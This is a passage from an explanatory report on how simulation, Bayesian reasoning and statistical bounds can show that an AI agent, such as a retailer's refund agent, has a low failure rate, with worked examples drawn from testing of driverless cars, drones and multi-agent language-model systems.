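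A group of 1,000 imaginary agents with the same test record as this one can illustrate Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. Of these agents, 600 would be sound and 400 unsound. In the simulation, 570 of the sound agents and 120 of the unsound ones would pass. A pass therefore raises the retailer's confidence that its agent is sound from 60% to 570/690, or about 83%. The other 30 sound agents and 280 unsound ones would fail, so a failure lowers that confidence to 30/310, or about 10%.

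The strength of the evidence depends on how differently sound and unsound agents perform. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), which sets out a method for building safety arguments, likewise requires evidence to discriminate between a claim and its counterclaim. If 90% of unsound agents could pass the simulation, a pass would raise confidence that the agent is sound only from 60% to 61%, however many hours of conversation were simulated.

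The 30% figure must also be the pass rate among unsound agents that have already passed the conventional tests. Their faults will mostly be kinds that conventional tests tend to miss. If the simulation tends to miss the same kinds of fault, as simulator B does, many more of these agents will pass it. At a pass rate of 70%, for example, confidence would rise only to 67%. A developer who measured the pass rate on agents with all sorts of faults, including ones that a unit test would have caught, would overestimate how much the simulation adds.

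### When two kinds of evidence share an assumption

Safety engineers call an argument two-legged if two separate sets of evidence support the same claim. Each leg depends on assumptions, and the second leg helps less if its assumptions are likely to be wrong when the first leg's are. For the refund agent, the integration tests and the simulation might both take their correct answers from the same copy of the refund policy. If that copy is out of date, the agent can pass both and still make wrong payments.

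Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, show the effect with a calculation. Each leg would justify 90% confidence if its assumptions were certainly true, but there is a 10% chance that they are false. They conservatively treat the claim as false if it rests only on false assumptions. One leg alone then gives 81% confidence (90% × 90%).

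With two legs, the claim loses all support only if both sets of assumptions are false. If the two sets are independent, the chance of this is 1% and confidence rises to 89.1%. If the chance is 5%, confidence rises to 85.5%. If the two sets are always false together, the chance is 10% and confidence stays at 81%, so the second leg adds nothing. Confidence never exceeds 90% because the calculation assumes that two valid legs support the claim no more strongly than one.

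*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) analyses a fuller model of a safety system. The claim is that the system fails less than once in 1,000 demands. One leg of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure, and the other is a mathematical proof that the program meets its specification. The tests depend on an oracle, the means of deciding whether a result is correct, and the proof depends on the specification. Either the oracle or the specification could be wrong, and someone who misunderstood what the system should do might get both wrong.

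For one set of beliefs about these matters, each leg alone leaves a 12% doubt about the claim, and the two together leave 4.5%. That is a large improvement, although multiplying the two doubts would give 1.4%. In another case, the oracle and the specification each have a 20% chance of being wrong, and there is a 10% chance that both are wrong. Testing alone then leaves a 7.4% doubt, and adding the proof reduces it only to 6.2%.

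### How more good news can lower confidence

Littlewood and Wright also found that a successful second leg can lower confidence in the claim. In their example, confidence starts at 80%. The proof alone would raise it to 96.6%, and the tests alone to 99.96%. But if the tests succeed first and the proof then succeeds too, confidence falls from 99.96% to 96.7%.

This happens because a successful proof casts doubt on the specification. The expert in the example thinks there is only about a 1% chance that the program is flawless, and a flawed program almost never passes the proof if the specification is right. Success is therefore very unlikely under a right specification, whereas the model assumes that the proof always succeeds under a wrong one. A successful proof therefore raises the probability that the specification is wrong from about 0.04% to 3.7%. In this example, when the specification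 is wrong, the oracle usually is too, so the tests also lose much of their value.

Littlewood and Wright acknowledge that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they do not say whether the problem would arise with real experts. Their cautious assumption that a program always passes when its specification is wrong may also exaggerate the effect. They found no case in their numerical searches where adding successful tests to a successful proof lowered confidence.

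Something similar could happen with the refund agent, however. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the program that checks the simulated payments is broken and passes everything. Suppose also that, if the program works, even a sound agent has at most a 5% chance of a perfect score on the simulation's 5,000 difficult disputes. If the agent does get a perfect score, the chance that the program is broken rises to at least about 17%. If the integration tests use the same program, their results become doubtful too. The retailer could avoid much of this problem by first testing whether the program rejects payments known to be wrong.

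### The objection that the inputs are guesses

All these calculations need input numbers, and so far most of those numbers have been invented. In a NASA report, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) wrote that they knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results when working safety engineers used it. They observed that supporters usually present an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a study of past cases. The refund agent examples are open to the same criticism.

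*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found similar difficulties with arguments about advanced AI. Experts often have to judge their confidence in each part of an argument subjectively, and small doubts build up. In an argument with seven parts, each part needed 99.3% confidence for the whole to reach 95%. If confidence in each part is 90%, multiplying gives only 48% for the whole.

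But multiplication is not always appropriate. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) distinguishes combining several sources of evidence for the same claim from combining different claims. If the refund limit and the identity check must both work, doubts about each reduce confidence in the whole. When a unit test and a simulation both support the same claim about wrong payments, adding the simulation will usually raise confidence, though this doesn't make the estimates any more reliable.

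One reply to the objection is sensitivity analysis, which means changing the inputs to see whether the conclusion changes. This table repeats the Bayesian calculation with different guesses, keeping the pass rate for sound agents at 95%.

| Confidence before the simulation | If 10% of unsound agents pass | If 30% pass | If 60% pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 86% | 68% | 51% |
| 60% | 93% | 83% | 70% |
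| 80% | 97% | 93% | 86% |

If the retailer requires 90% confidence, a passed simulation is enough in only three of the nine cases. The decision depends heavily on the guesses, so the retailer should not treat the original 83% as a finding. If it required only 50%, because small refunds are cheap and easy to recover, it could go ahead in every case without knowing which guess was right.

Sensitivity analysis can also show how fragile a testing strategy is. In the six-fault example from Frankl and colleagues, a debug tester who is certain to find all five small faults always reaches the target failure rate of 1%. If the chance of finding each one drops to 70%, the chance of reaching the target falls to 18%. Few testers know their detection rates well enough to tell which case applies to them.

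Another reply is to replace unknown numbers with their worst possible values, as Bloomfield and Littlewood do to allow for false assumptions. If test results would justify 99% confidence in a claim, but there is a 1% chance that the assumptions behind them are false, the doubt about the claim is at most about 2%. More tests of the same kind could reduce that limit towards 1% but never below it, so at some point the retailer would do better to check the assumptions.

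Worst-case values can be very pessimistic. If the retailer knows only that conventional tests miss 55% of faults and a simulator misses 45%, it can safely say only that both will miss no more than 45%. It can then claim only that the simulator adds at least 10 percentage points, although simulator A actually adds 35.5. In a two-legged argument, the worst case is that the assumptions of both legs always fail together, so a second leg of equal strength justifies no extra confidence.

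The retailer could replace some of the guesses with measurements. It could plant known faults in copies of its agent, discard the copies that fail the conventional tests, and run the rest through the simulation. The share that passed would estimate the number that varies across the columns of the table, but only for faults like the planted ones. The initial 60% is harder to measure, because the retailer would need a record of how earlier agents with similar test results performed in use.

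## How far simulated runs can bound a failure rate

A simulation usually consists of hundreds or thousands of runs, so treating it as a single pass-or-fail test wastes information. Under the right conditions, the number of runs without a failure also gives the bound on the failure rate that the retailer needs to tell a 1% error rate from a 2% one.

### Why the cases must come from real use

Conventional tests do not bound an agent's failure rate, however many of them it passes. A developer could check the refund limit with 3,000 different amounts and still not know what share of customers would receive a wrong payment, because the developer chose the amounts and real requests come in other proportions. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that even tests with 100% coverage leave the remaining risk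 unknown. Coverage measures which situations the tests have reached, and it can't be converted into a failure rate.

To estimate a failure rate, the retailer needs operational testing, which uses cases that match real use. It could pick 3,000 of last year's refund requests at random, have a simulated customer act out each one, and count the wrong payments. A reviewer doing a control walkthrough could also pick requests at random, but would learn little about a failure rate of 1% from following a handful of them.

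A tester can still concentrate on difficult cases if they know the real proportions. Suppose 90% of requests are routine, 9% are late returns and 1% are disputes. The retailer simulates 1,000 of each, and the agent fails in 1, 20 and 200 respectively. Pooling the runs gives a failure rate of 7.4%, which is far too high because disputes make up a third of the runs but only 1% of real requests. Weighting each class by its share of real requests gives 0.47%. The runs within each class must still be a random sample.

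Another approach is to assume that similar cases have similar results. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, do this for manoeuvres such as responding to a car that cuts in. If the vehicle avoids a collision in one case, they assume that it will very probably do so at slightly different distances and speeds, and they use a smaller range for harder cases. Enough passes then support a stated level of confidence that the vehicle can handle the manoeuvre. The assumption is less plausible for language, where a small change of wording may change a model's decision. The method also doesn't show how often a vehicle will crash in use, which the researchers test separately.

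### Counting runs without a failure

If the agent fails in a share *p* of cases and the runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all succeed is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a failure rate of 0.1%, this chance falls to 5% at about 3,000 runs. An agent with a higher failure rate would have less than a 5% chance of completing 3,000 clean runs, so the result bounds the rate at about 0.1% with 95% confidence. The number of clean runs needed for any bound *p* is:

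*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3/*p*

A bound of 1% therefore takes about 300 runs, and a bound of 0.01% takes about 30,000.

The 95% means that an agent whose failure rate is above the bound would fail the test at least 95% of the time. It does not mean that this agent has a 95% chance of being below the bound, because that chance also depends on what the retailer knew about the agent beforehand.

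Bounding the failure rate at 0.1% takes 3,000 runs if the agent never fails, about 4,700 if it fails once, and about 6,300 if it fails twice. Before testing starts, the tester should fix the number of runs and the number of failures allowed, because a tester who keeps adding runs until the result looks good enough will accept bad agents more than 5% of the time.

Requiring a clean record also rejects many good agents. An agent with a failure rate of 0.05%, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95% chance, it would need a failure rate nearly 60 times lower than the permitted rate. Where some failures are tolerable, as with small refunds, it makes more sense for the test to allow some. If an agent wrongly pays in 10 of 1,000 runs, the upper bound on its failure rate is 1.7%, low enough to rule out a rate of 2%.

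*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same arithmetic to road deaths. The United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, testers would need 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating a rate of that size to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet. A few million miles could be enough for injuries and crashes, because they are much more common. Wrong refunds are more common still, so the retailer can bound their rate much more easily.

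ISO 21448, an international standard for the safety of automated driving functions, uses the zero-failure formula to set how far a vehicle must drive without hazardous behaviour. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) adds that the calculation is justified only if the test drives sufficiently cover hazardous scenarios, including unknown ones.

### Runs that are not independent

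The formula counts only independent runs. If the retailer picks 300 requests and runs each ten times, it has 3,000 runs but perhaps much less information than that number suggests. If the agent's result depended entirely on the request, the repeats would add nothing, and the bound would be 1%. If the result depended only on chance, the repeats would count in full, and the bound would be 0.1%. Survey statisticians use an approximate formula for situations in between:

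effective number of runs = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

Here *m* is the number of repeats and *r* is the correlation between them. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 runs count as about 545 independent runs, and the bound on the failure rate is about 0.55%. The retailer cannot measure the correlation from runs that all succeeded, so it is safer to count requests instead of runs. The GPT-4o results on retail tasks are another reason to do so, because they depended heavily on the task.

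Variation in how the agent handles the same request does not invalidate the bound if every run uses a new request drawn at random. The result then averages over both that variation and the differences between requests, as real use does. If the retailer only wants a bound, it should therefore run 3,000 different requests once each.

Repeating a test case helps show whether an agent can handle it reliably. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran each chosen driving case three times and counted it as failed if the vehicle collided in any run. Three runs are enough to catch a fault that always causes a collision. But a vehicle that collides in one run out of ten has a 73% chance of passing all three, and a tester would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it collide.

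Dependence is harder to notice when a program generates the cases. If a language model writes 3,000 disputes from 50 templates, the disputes may amount to little more than 50 independent cases, which would give a bound of about 6%.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, derived cautious bounds for tests whose results may be correlated. They found that a clean record can sometimes justify less confidence than a record with some failures. This may be because an unbroken series of successes is also what you would expect if each result tended to repeat the previous one. They also found that unless an assessor has a certain level of confidence before testing starts, even favourable results will eventually lower it.

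Real records raise similar problems. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that decides whether to override a driverless car. They treat the monitor's successive decisions as independent only as an approximation at best, because one may affect another. They also show that an assessor who has only the total number of failures, not separate counts of missed dangers and false alarms, can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. The retailer should likewise record wrong payments and wrong refusals separately.

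### What earlier evidence is worth in runs

The zero-failure bound does not use what the retailer already knew about the agent. Ordinary Bayesian methods can, but they require a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people could justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) develops a version for driverless cars in which the assessor mainly has to state a confidence *θ* that the system meets an engineering goal *ε*, a failure rate lower than the rate *p* that the assessor wants to claim. Infinitely many full sets of probabilities fit this statement, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

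When there are no failures, the worst case is that the system only just meets its goal, with probability *θ*, or otherwise fails at a rate just above *p*. Bayes' rule then gives the confidence after *n* clean runs:

confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)^*n* + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)^*n*]

In the paper's main example, the claim is that driverless cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers, and the goal is a death rate 100 times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident beforehand that the cars meet the goal needs 69 million miles without a death, and one who is 10% confident needs 476 million. RAND's figure is 275 million, but the comparison is rough because 95% confidence means something different in the two methods.

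The next table applies the formula to the refund agent, with a claimed rate of 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%.

| Confidence beforehand that the agent meets the goal | Clean runs needed for 95% confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 5,700 |
| 60% | About 2,800 |
| 90% | About 830 |

If better conventional tests could raise the initial confidence from 60% to 90%, the retailer would need about 2,000 fewer simulated runs. Zhao and colleagues suggest that, for vehicles, this confidence could come from simulations or from checks on simple safety systems, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop. The refund limit is a similar safeguard, but it does not stop wrong payments below it. Tests of the limit therefore do little to justify 90% confidence in the agent's decisions about small refunds.

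No number of clean runs can support a claim of a failure rate below the goal, because the assessor has given no reason to believe the rate is that low. Failures also greatly increase the amount of testing needed. In another of the paper's examples, an assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs 3.9 billion miles if there has been one death, while the formula gives only about 190 million for no deaths. This is because, in the worst case after a death, the vehicle is either nearly perfect or worse than claimed, and a nearly perfect vehicle would hardly ever have caused a death.

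Changes to the system reduce the value of earlier tests. Suppose a car has driven the required 69 million miles and the developer then updates it. If the assessor is 99% sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs about 19 million more miles without a death. If the assessor is only 80% sure, it needs about 170 million. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) is stricter and accepts test evidence only for the version tested. Under that rule, a retailer would have to restart testing each time it rewrote its agent's instructions.

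### Making rare failures happen more often

A simulator can make dangerous situations common and then correct the result for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. Let *P*(*x*) be the probability of a case *x* in real use and *q*(*x*) its probability in the simulator. Each failure then counts with a weight of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*):

failure rate ≈ (1/*n*) × (sum of *P*(*x*)/*q*(*x*) over the runs that failed)

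For example, the connection to the payment system might drop in one refund out of 10,000, and this might sometimes cause the agent to pay twice. The retailer makes the connection drop in half of 1,000 simulated runs, and the agent pays twice in 10 of them. Each failure has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated real rate is 10 × 0.0002/1,000, or two in a million. Plain sampling would show such a failure only about once in 500,000 runs.

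This estimate is reliable only for failures that follow a dropped connection. The other 500 runs were ordinary cases, and none failed. On their own, they bound the failure rate for ordinary cases at 0.6%, which is 3,000 times higher than two in a million. A single failure among them would have had a weight of about 2 and raised the overall estimate to 0.2%. The retailer also needs real records of how often the connection drops. If it actually drops once in 2,000 refunds, the estimate is five times too low.

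Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, applied importance sampling to complicated traffic. They trained the simulated cars around the test vehicle to make dangerous moves at selected moments and otherwise drive as people do. On a two-lane highway, the vehicle crashed in 0.3% of these runs, compared with about 1.6 in ten million in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, both methods gave the same crash rate, but importance sampling reached the same precision with about 91,000 runs instead of 190 million.

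In 2026, several of the same researchers tested whole trips in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track. Liu and colleagues ran about 3,500 laps with Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system. They estimated that it would crash about three times per 1,000 miles, or 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. The runs also exposed a fault that left the car stuck in a roundabout, and the developers then fixed it. But a vehicle that crashes about every 330 miles would also crash soon in plain simulation, so this was not a demanding test of the acceleration.

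The researchers checked the simulated human drivers against Michigan's crash records. The simulated drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, and the real ones 3.00 times. Some of this agreement comes from the method, which adjusts how often simulated drivers make mistakes until their crashes resemble the real statistics.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) extends importance sampling to language models. The method keeps the input fixed and estimates how often the model's own variation leads to a particular failure. It adjusts a copy of the model until the failure becomes common, collects outputs from the copy, and weights each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

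For one family of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the computation needed to adjust the copy. The estimates were still rough. With 128 samples each from the small model GPT-2, 95% of repeated estimates for events rarer than one in ten million were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. The results can also be badly wrong if the copy finds one route to the failure and neglects others. The largest model tested had about 2.6 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models. The retailer could use the method only if it had access to its model's parameters, which commercial suppliers often do not share.

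### Cases missing from the simulator

All these methods measure failures only in cases that the simulator can produce. Suppose a share *d* of real cases is missing, perhaps because no simulated customer ever writes in Spanish or sends a photograph of a damaged parcel. The simulation provides no evidence about these cases, so the cautious assumption is that the agent might always fail in them. If the runs give a bound *b* for the cases that the simulator does include, the bound for real use is:

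*d* + (1 − *d*) × *b*

The bound cannot fall below *d*, the share of cases missing from the simulation, however many runs the retailer adds. If 1% of cases are missing, 3,000 runs without a failure give a bound of 1% + 99% × 0.1%, or about 1.1%.

| Share of real cases missing | 300 clean runs | 3,000 clean runs | 30,000 clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.10% | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 1.1% | 0.20% | 0.11% |
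| 1% | 2.0% | 1.1% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 5.01% |

If the simulator cannot produce 1% of cases, increasing the number of runs from 3,000 to 30,000 hardly changes the bound. Halving the missing share would reduce the bound to about 0.6% with the same 3,000 runs. Importance sampling does not remove the limit set by the missing cases, because it can only reweight cases that the simulator produces.

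The Autoware test had a large gap of this kind. To simplify the test, Liu and colleagues gave the driving software the exact positions of other road users instead of making it work them out from sensor data, so no crash could result from failing to detect a pedestrian. This matters little for a system that already crashes so often, but the same simplification could make a much better vehicle look safer than it is.

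Even for cases the simulator includes, the agent may behave differently in reality. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separate random error, which shrinks as testers add runs, from the simulator's bias, which remains until someone improves the simulator. Finding that bias requires comparing simulated runs with real trials.

The retailer can estimate the missing share by drawing a random sample of recent requests and checking whether the simulator could have produced each one. If it could have produced all 300 requests sampled, the missing share is below 1% with 95% confidence, by the same formula as before. Showing that the share is below 0.1% would take 3,000 requests. The retailer receives that many in about nine days, but someone has to judge each one, and a lenient judge would make the simulator look more complete than it is. This bound and the bound from the simulated runs each have a 5% chance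 of being wrong, so the combined result is guaranteed only 90% confidence.

The 1.1% bound pessimistically assumes that the agent fails in every missing case. If other evidence showed that it fails in at most a tenth of them, the bound would fall to about 0.2%. The retailer could also stop the agent from handling some of these cases, for instance by having the harness pass every request with a photograph to staff. A few unit and integration tests could check that rule without simulating customers who send photographs.

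## Experiments that set several kinds of test against the same faults

The most direct way to measure what simulation adds is to take a system with known faults, test it in several ways and record which tests find which faults. Few researchers have done this. The closest experiments concern driverless cars, drones and, in 2026, language-model agents, but each leaves out part of the comparison.

### A steering network alone and in a simulated car

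In *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021) tested three neural networks that steer a car using images from a front camera. In the offline test, each network received a fixed series of images from a drive and proposed a steering angle for each one. A network failed if its angles were wrong by 2.5 degrees or more on average. This resembles a unit test because the inputs are fixed, so the network's mistakes do not affect the images it receives next.

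In the online test, the network steered a simulated car, so each mistake changed the next image. The network failed if the car strayed about a metre or more from the centre of its lane. Both tests used the same 90 scenarios, which combined different roads, weather, traffic and surroundings.

| Network | Scenarios failed in simulation | Also failed offline | Passed offline | Failed only offline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
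| Autumn | 76 | 36 | 40 | 1 |
| Chauffeur | 72 | 15 | 57 | 0 |
| Komanda | 76 | 23 | 53 | 1 |
| Total | 224 | 74 | 150 | 2 |

The offline test missed two thirds of the failures. The researchers attribute this to small steering errors adding up. In one scenario, the network's error stayed below one degree on every image, yet the car drifted more than 1.5 metres from the centre. When the network failed the offline test, the simulated car nearly always failed too. The two exceptions were borderline cases on short roads, which ended before the car had drifted far enough to fail.

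A refund agent could fail in a similar way by conceding a little in each message until it has promised a refund. A developer who used a fixed conversation and graded each reply separately might pass every reply.

The researchers used the simulation to decide what counted as a failure, so the results cannot show how many failures it missed. One weakness in a network could also cause many of the 224 failures, so 224 is not a count of separate faults.

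The networks were also poor drivers, failing in at least 80% of the simulated scenarios. In the offline test, each failed between 15 and 37 of the 90 scenarios, which would have been reason enough to keep all three off the road. The simulation showed more fully where they failed, and it would matter more for a better network that passed nearly every offline test.

Simulation also took up to half an hour per scenario, so Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions, such as a type of road or weather, in which the offline result could replace the simulated one. After more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, their best rule for predicting that the two tests would agree was right only 71% of the time.

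### The seconds before a failure

In *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023) challenged the conclusion that offline tests miss so much. They replicated an earlier version of the experiment, which Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2019) ran with two networks and 50 scenarios and reported in *Comparing Offline and Online Testing of Deep Neural Networks*.

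They objected that an average over a whole drive can hide a serious error. Suppose a network is wrong by one degree for 57 seconds and then by 20 degrees for three seconds, which takes the car off the road. Its average error is just under two degrees, so it passes. They also objected that the correct angles came from an autopilot that stayed in its lane. The offline images therefore showed the road from a well-driven car, whereas in the simulation the network often received images from a car that was already drifting.

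Stocco and colleagues used a small radio-controlled car on an 11-metre track and a simulated copy of both. They added fog, noise and other disturbances to the camera images until the car left the track, then examined only the three seconds before that. They took the correct steering angle for each image from the most similar image in recordings of a human driver. By this measure, the network's errors were large before most failures, and the offline and online results largely agreed for both the real and the simulated car. The failure-free cases came from only four laps, so the experiment was a weak test of false alarms.

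The two findings are compatible. Stocco and colleagues showed that a network's individual predictions usually contain signs of a coming failure. But they could find the right three seconds only because they knew when the car had left the track, and they used images from that drive. A developer with only an offline test has neither the time of the failure nor the images from the drive. The improved method can help explain a failure that a full run has exposed, but it doesn't remove the need for the run.

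A fairer offline test might score each recorded drive by its worst three seconds, because this would not require knowing when the car failed. It would probably find more failures than using the average does, although recordings of good driving contain few images from a drifting car.

Smaller tests can also reproduce failures that a simulation has already found. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) recorded the messages between the parts of a driving system during full simulations and used them to rebuild the inputs to the planning module, which decides how the car should move. Tests of that module alone detected the same 658 collision failures as the full simulations, gave the same result every time, and cut the time needed to reproduce a failure by 44% to 78%.

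The module tests got their inputs from the simulations, so the equal totals of 658 do not show that simulation added nothing. A fair experiment must therefore record which method found each fault without help from the others.

### Drone faults that simulation could reproduce

In *Crashing simulated planes is cheap* (2018), Timperley, Afzal and colleagues examined 228 bugs that developers had fixed in ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones, model planes and ground vehicles. For each bug, they worked out what was needed to trigger and notice it. Only 10 required particular physical hardware, 13 required several events at once, and 22 required certain surroundings or conditions, such as wind. This surprised the researchers, who had expected most real bugs to be hard to reproduce in simulation.

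More than a third of the bugs (81) appeared only with certain settings. A simulation that always used the default settings could therefore miss many bugs that it would reproduce with other settings.

The study shows how many bugs a simulation could expose, but not how many it would find. The researchers classified most bugs by reading the fix and its description, and ran the faulty program only in some cases. For many of the bugs, they also could not tell whether developers had found them in simulation or in real flights.

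The study also does not show what simulation adds to unit tests. In one case, a missing line of code caused the command to release a parachute to start a motor test as well. The researchers exposed this by sending the command to a simulated drone that was not armed for flight. A unit test of the command could also have exposed it, if someone had thought to write one.

Counting bugs can also hide how much harm they do. According to *Avis* (2021), mistakes in handling sensors made up 20% of the reported bugs in ArduPilot and PX4, another autopilot, but 40% of those that caused a crash. Developers had unit tests for the code that handles failed sensors, but had not checked it thoroughly in different environments. Simulation is well suited to such checks because the right response to a failed sensor may depend on the drone's height, speed and surroundings.

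*A Study on Software Bugs in Unmanned Aircraft Systems* adds that simulation showed sensor bugs to be more frequent and more serious than the projects' code repositories indicated. Timperley and colleagues took their 228 bugs from such a repository and counted unreliable sensors among the surrounding conditions, so they may have underestimated how many important bugs need a detailed simulation.

### Planted changes in teams of agents

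In *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026) planted faults in systems where several language-model agents share the work. One system handles customer service for an airline. A triage agent receives each message and passes it either to an agent that answers common questions or to one that books seats. The question-answering agent must not change anyone's seat, and the software blocks it if it tries.

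The researchers took ten such systems, with a total of 49 agents and 47 tools, and made 1,084 copies, each with one change, such as a missing handoff between agents, a connection to the wrong tool, a tool that returned errors, a lifted restriction or a deleted set of instructions. They ran each relevant test three times on the original and three times on the altered copy. They counted a test as detecting the change if at least two of its three runs on the copy differed from the original's usual behaviour. The experiment took 29,601 agent runs.

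Kahani and Bagherzadeh used three criteria for a difference:

- **Structure:** the agents used different tools, made different handoffs or ran into different restrictions.
- **Outcome:** the system completed a task that it had previously refused, or the reverse, or it took its steps in a different order.
- **Safety:** an agent succeeded in using a tool that the original system forbade.

The researchers built three sets of tests to imitate common practice. The "developer" suite covers the agents within two handoffs of the entry point and the tools those agents may use. The "end-to-end" suite reaches every agent once and tries at most one tool for each. The random suite is a 10% sample of all the tests the researchers could derive from the system's structure.

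| Test suite | Structure (983 changes) | Outcome (1,010 changes) | Safety (177 changes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 71.7% | 72.5% | 55.9% |
| End-to-end | 56.0% | 56.3% | 50.3% |
| Random | 48.8% | 50.6% | 40.1% |

A reference suite with a test for every agent, permitted tool, handoff and restriction scored 100% on all three criteria. It could not have scored less, because the researchers counted a change as detectable only if one of that suite's tests had detected it. On the structural criterion, this rule excluded 101 of the 1,084 changes. If those 101 had counted as misses, the developer suite would have scored 65%, although some of them may not have affected behaviour.

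All four suites run the whole system with a real model and differ only in what they exercise. The experiment therefore compares different selections of full runs and does not compare simulation with conventional testing. Each test is also a single written request, without a simulated customer who argues back.

The experiment does show that running the whole agent does not by itself test its permissions. An agent that receives an ordinary question about baggage rarely tries to change a seat, so testers may never notice that it now could. Testers can check the restriction reliably only by asking the agent to do what the restriction forbids. With a more obedient model, ordinary tests would be even less likely to reveal the fault, because the model would hardly ever attempt a forbidden action unprompted. Kahani and Bagherzadeh point out that the three imitation suites would score zero on safety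 if the model never did so.

The three suites scored lowest on removed restrictions, which they detected in only 19% to 28% of cases on the outcome criterion. These figures are less alarming than they look because, in this experiment, removing a restriction did not add the tool to the agent's list of permitted tools, so the agent still could not use it. Moving a forbidden tool to the permitted list was more dangerous, and the suites detected this in 49% to 62% of cases.

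A unit test could detect either change with far less computation. Without running a model, it would check in the permission list that the question-answering agent may not change seats. The retailer could use the same kind of test to check that only the refund agent can send payments. But a test of the permission list cannot show whether rewritten instructions still lead an agent to good decisions. Testing that requires runs with the real model and suitable test cases. The developer suite detected deleted instructions in only 38% of cases, and the end-to-end suite in 32%.

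The suites are hard to compare partly because they differ in size. For the airline, the reference suite has 13 tests, the end-to-end suite five and the random suite about one, so part of the gap may come from the number of tests rather than their choice. A test can also appear, by chance, to detect a change that had no effect. If an unaltered agent behaves unusually in 20% of its runs, at least two runs out of three will be unusual about 10% of the time. A larger suite has more opportunities for such false detections.

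All the runs used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, and the researchers expect the exact scores to differ for other models.

### Planted mistakes in an agent's instructions

Tuan and Sanyal compared four ways of writing test scenarios for agents in finance, banking, insurance and healthcare. They planted 25 mistakes in the agents' instructions. For example, a Vietnamese bank may keep a loan in the safest category until it is ten days overdue, but one of the mistakes put the limit at 30 days.

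Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 1,800 scenarios, 450 with each of four methods, which differed in the information they gave the model. The richest input was an ontology, a structured description of an industry's roles, rules and measures. The same model then judged how many of 125 legal requirements the scenarios covered and, for each mistake, whether any scenario should expose it and whether it came to light when the agent ran.

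| Information given to the model | Requirements covered | Mistakes with a suitable scenario | Mistakes detected in a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's role and industry | 41% | 59% | 48% |
| Types of user and scenario | 33% | 57% | 53% |
| Text excerpts from the ontology | 45% | 64% | 57% |
| Full ontology | 48% | 55% | 40% |

The method with the best coverage detected the fewest mistakes. This can happen because a scenario may involve a rule without revealing whether the agent has the rule right. If a simulated loan is 60 days overdue, an agent with a 30-day limit and one with a 10-day limit will both move it out of the safest category. Only a loan between 11 and 30 days overdue distinguishes them. A retailer could be misled in the same way if it reported how many clauses of its refund policy the simulation had covered.

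These results don't show that the full ontology makes scenarios worse at finding faults. The gap between 40% and 57% is about four of the 25 mistakes. Tuan and Sanyal also found no significant difference between the methods in how many mistakes had a suitable scenario. When they repeated the experiment with the model Qwen 2.5 72B writing the scenarios, those written with the full ontology detected 56% of the mistakes.

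That repeat also casts doubt on the judge, which found suitable scenarios for only 40% of the mistakes but counted 56% as detected in a run. By the paper's definitions, a mistake should count as detected only if a suitable scenario exposed it, so the second figure should not be higher than the first. The judge also examined replies only from agents with planted mistakes, so the detection rates include no check for false alarms.

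Tuan founded the company whose platform the experiment evaluates, and the same author designed both the ontology and the checklist of legal requirements. The paper discloses this and reports the unfavourable results in full.

The experiment had no conventional tests to compare with the simulations. Some of the mistakes were wrong numbers in written instructions, and a reviewer who compared the instructions with the regulations during a control walkthrough might have found those faster than any simulated conversation.

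### Whether a unit test would have caught the accented names

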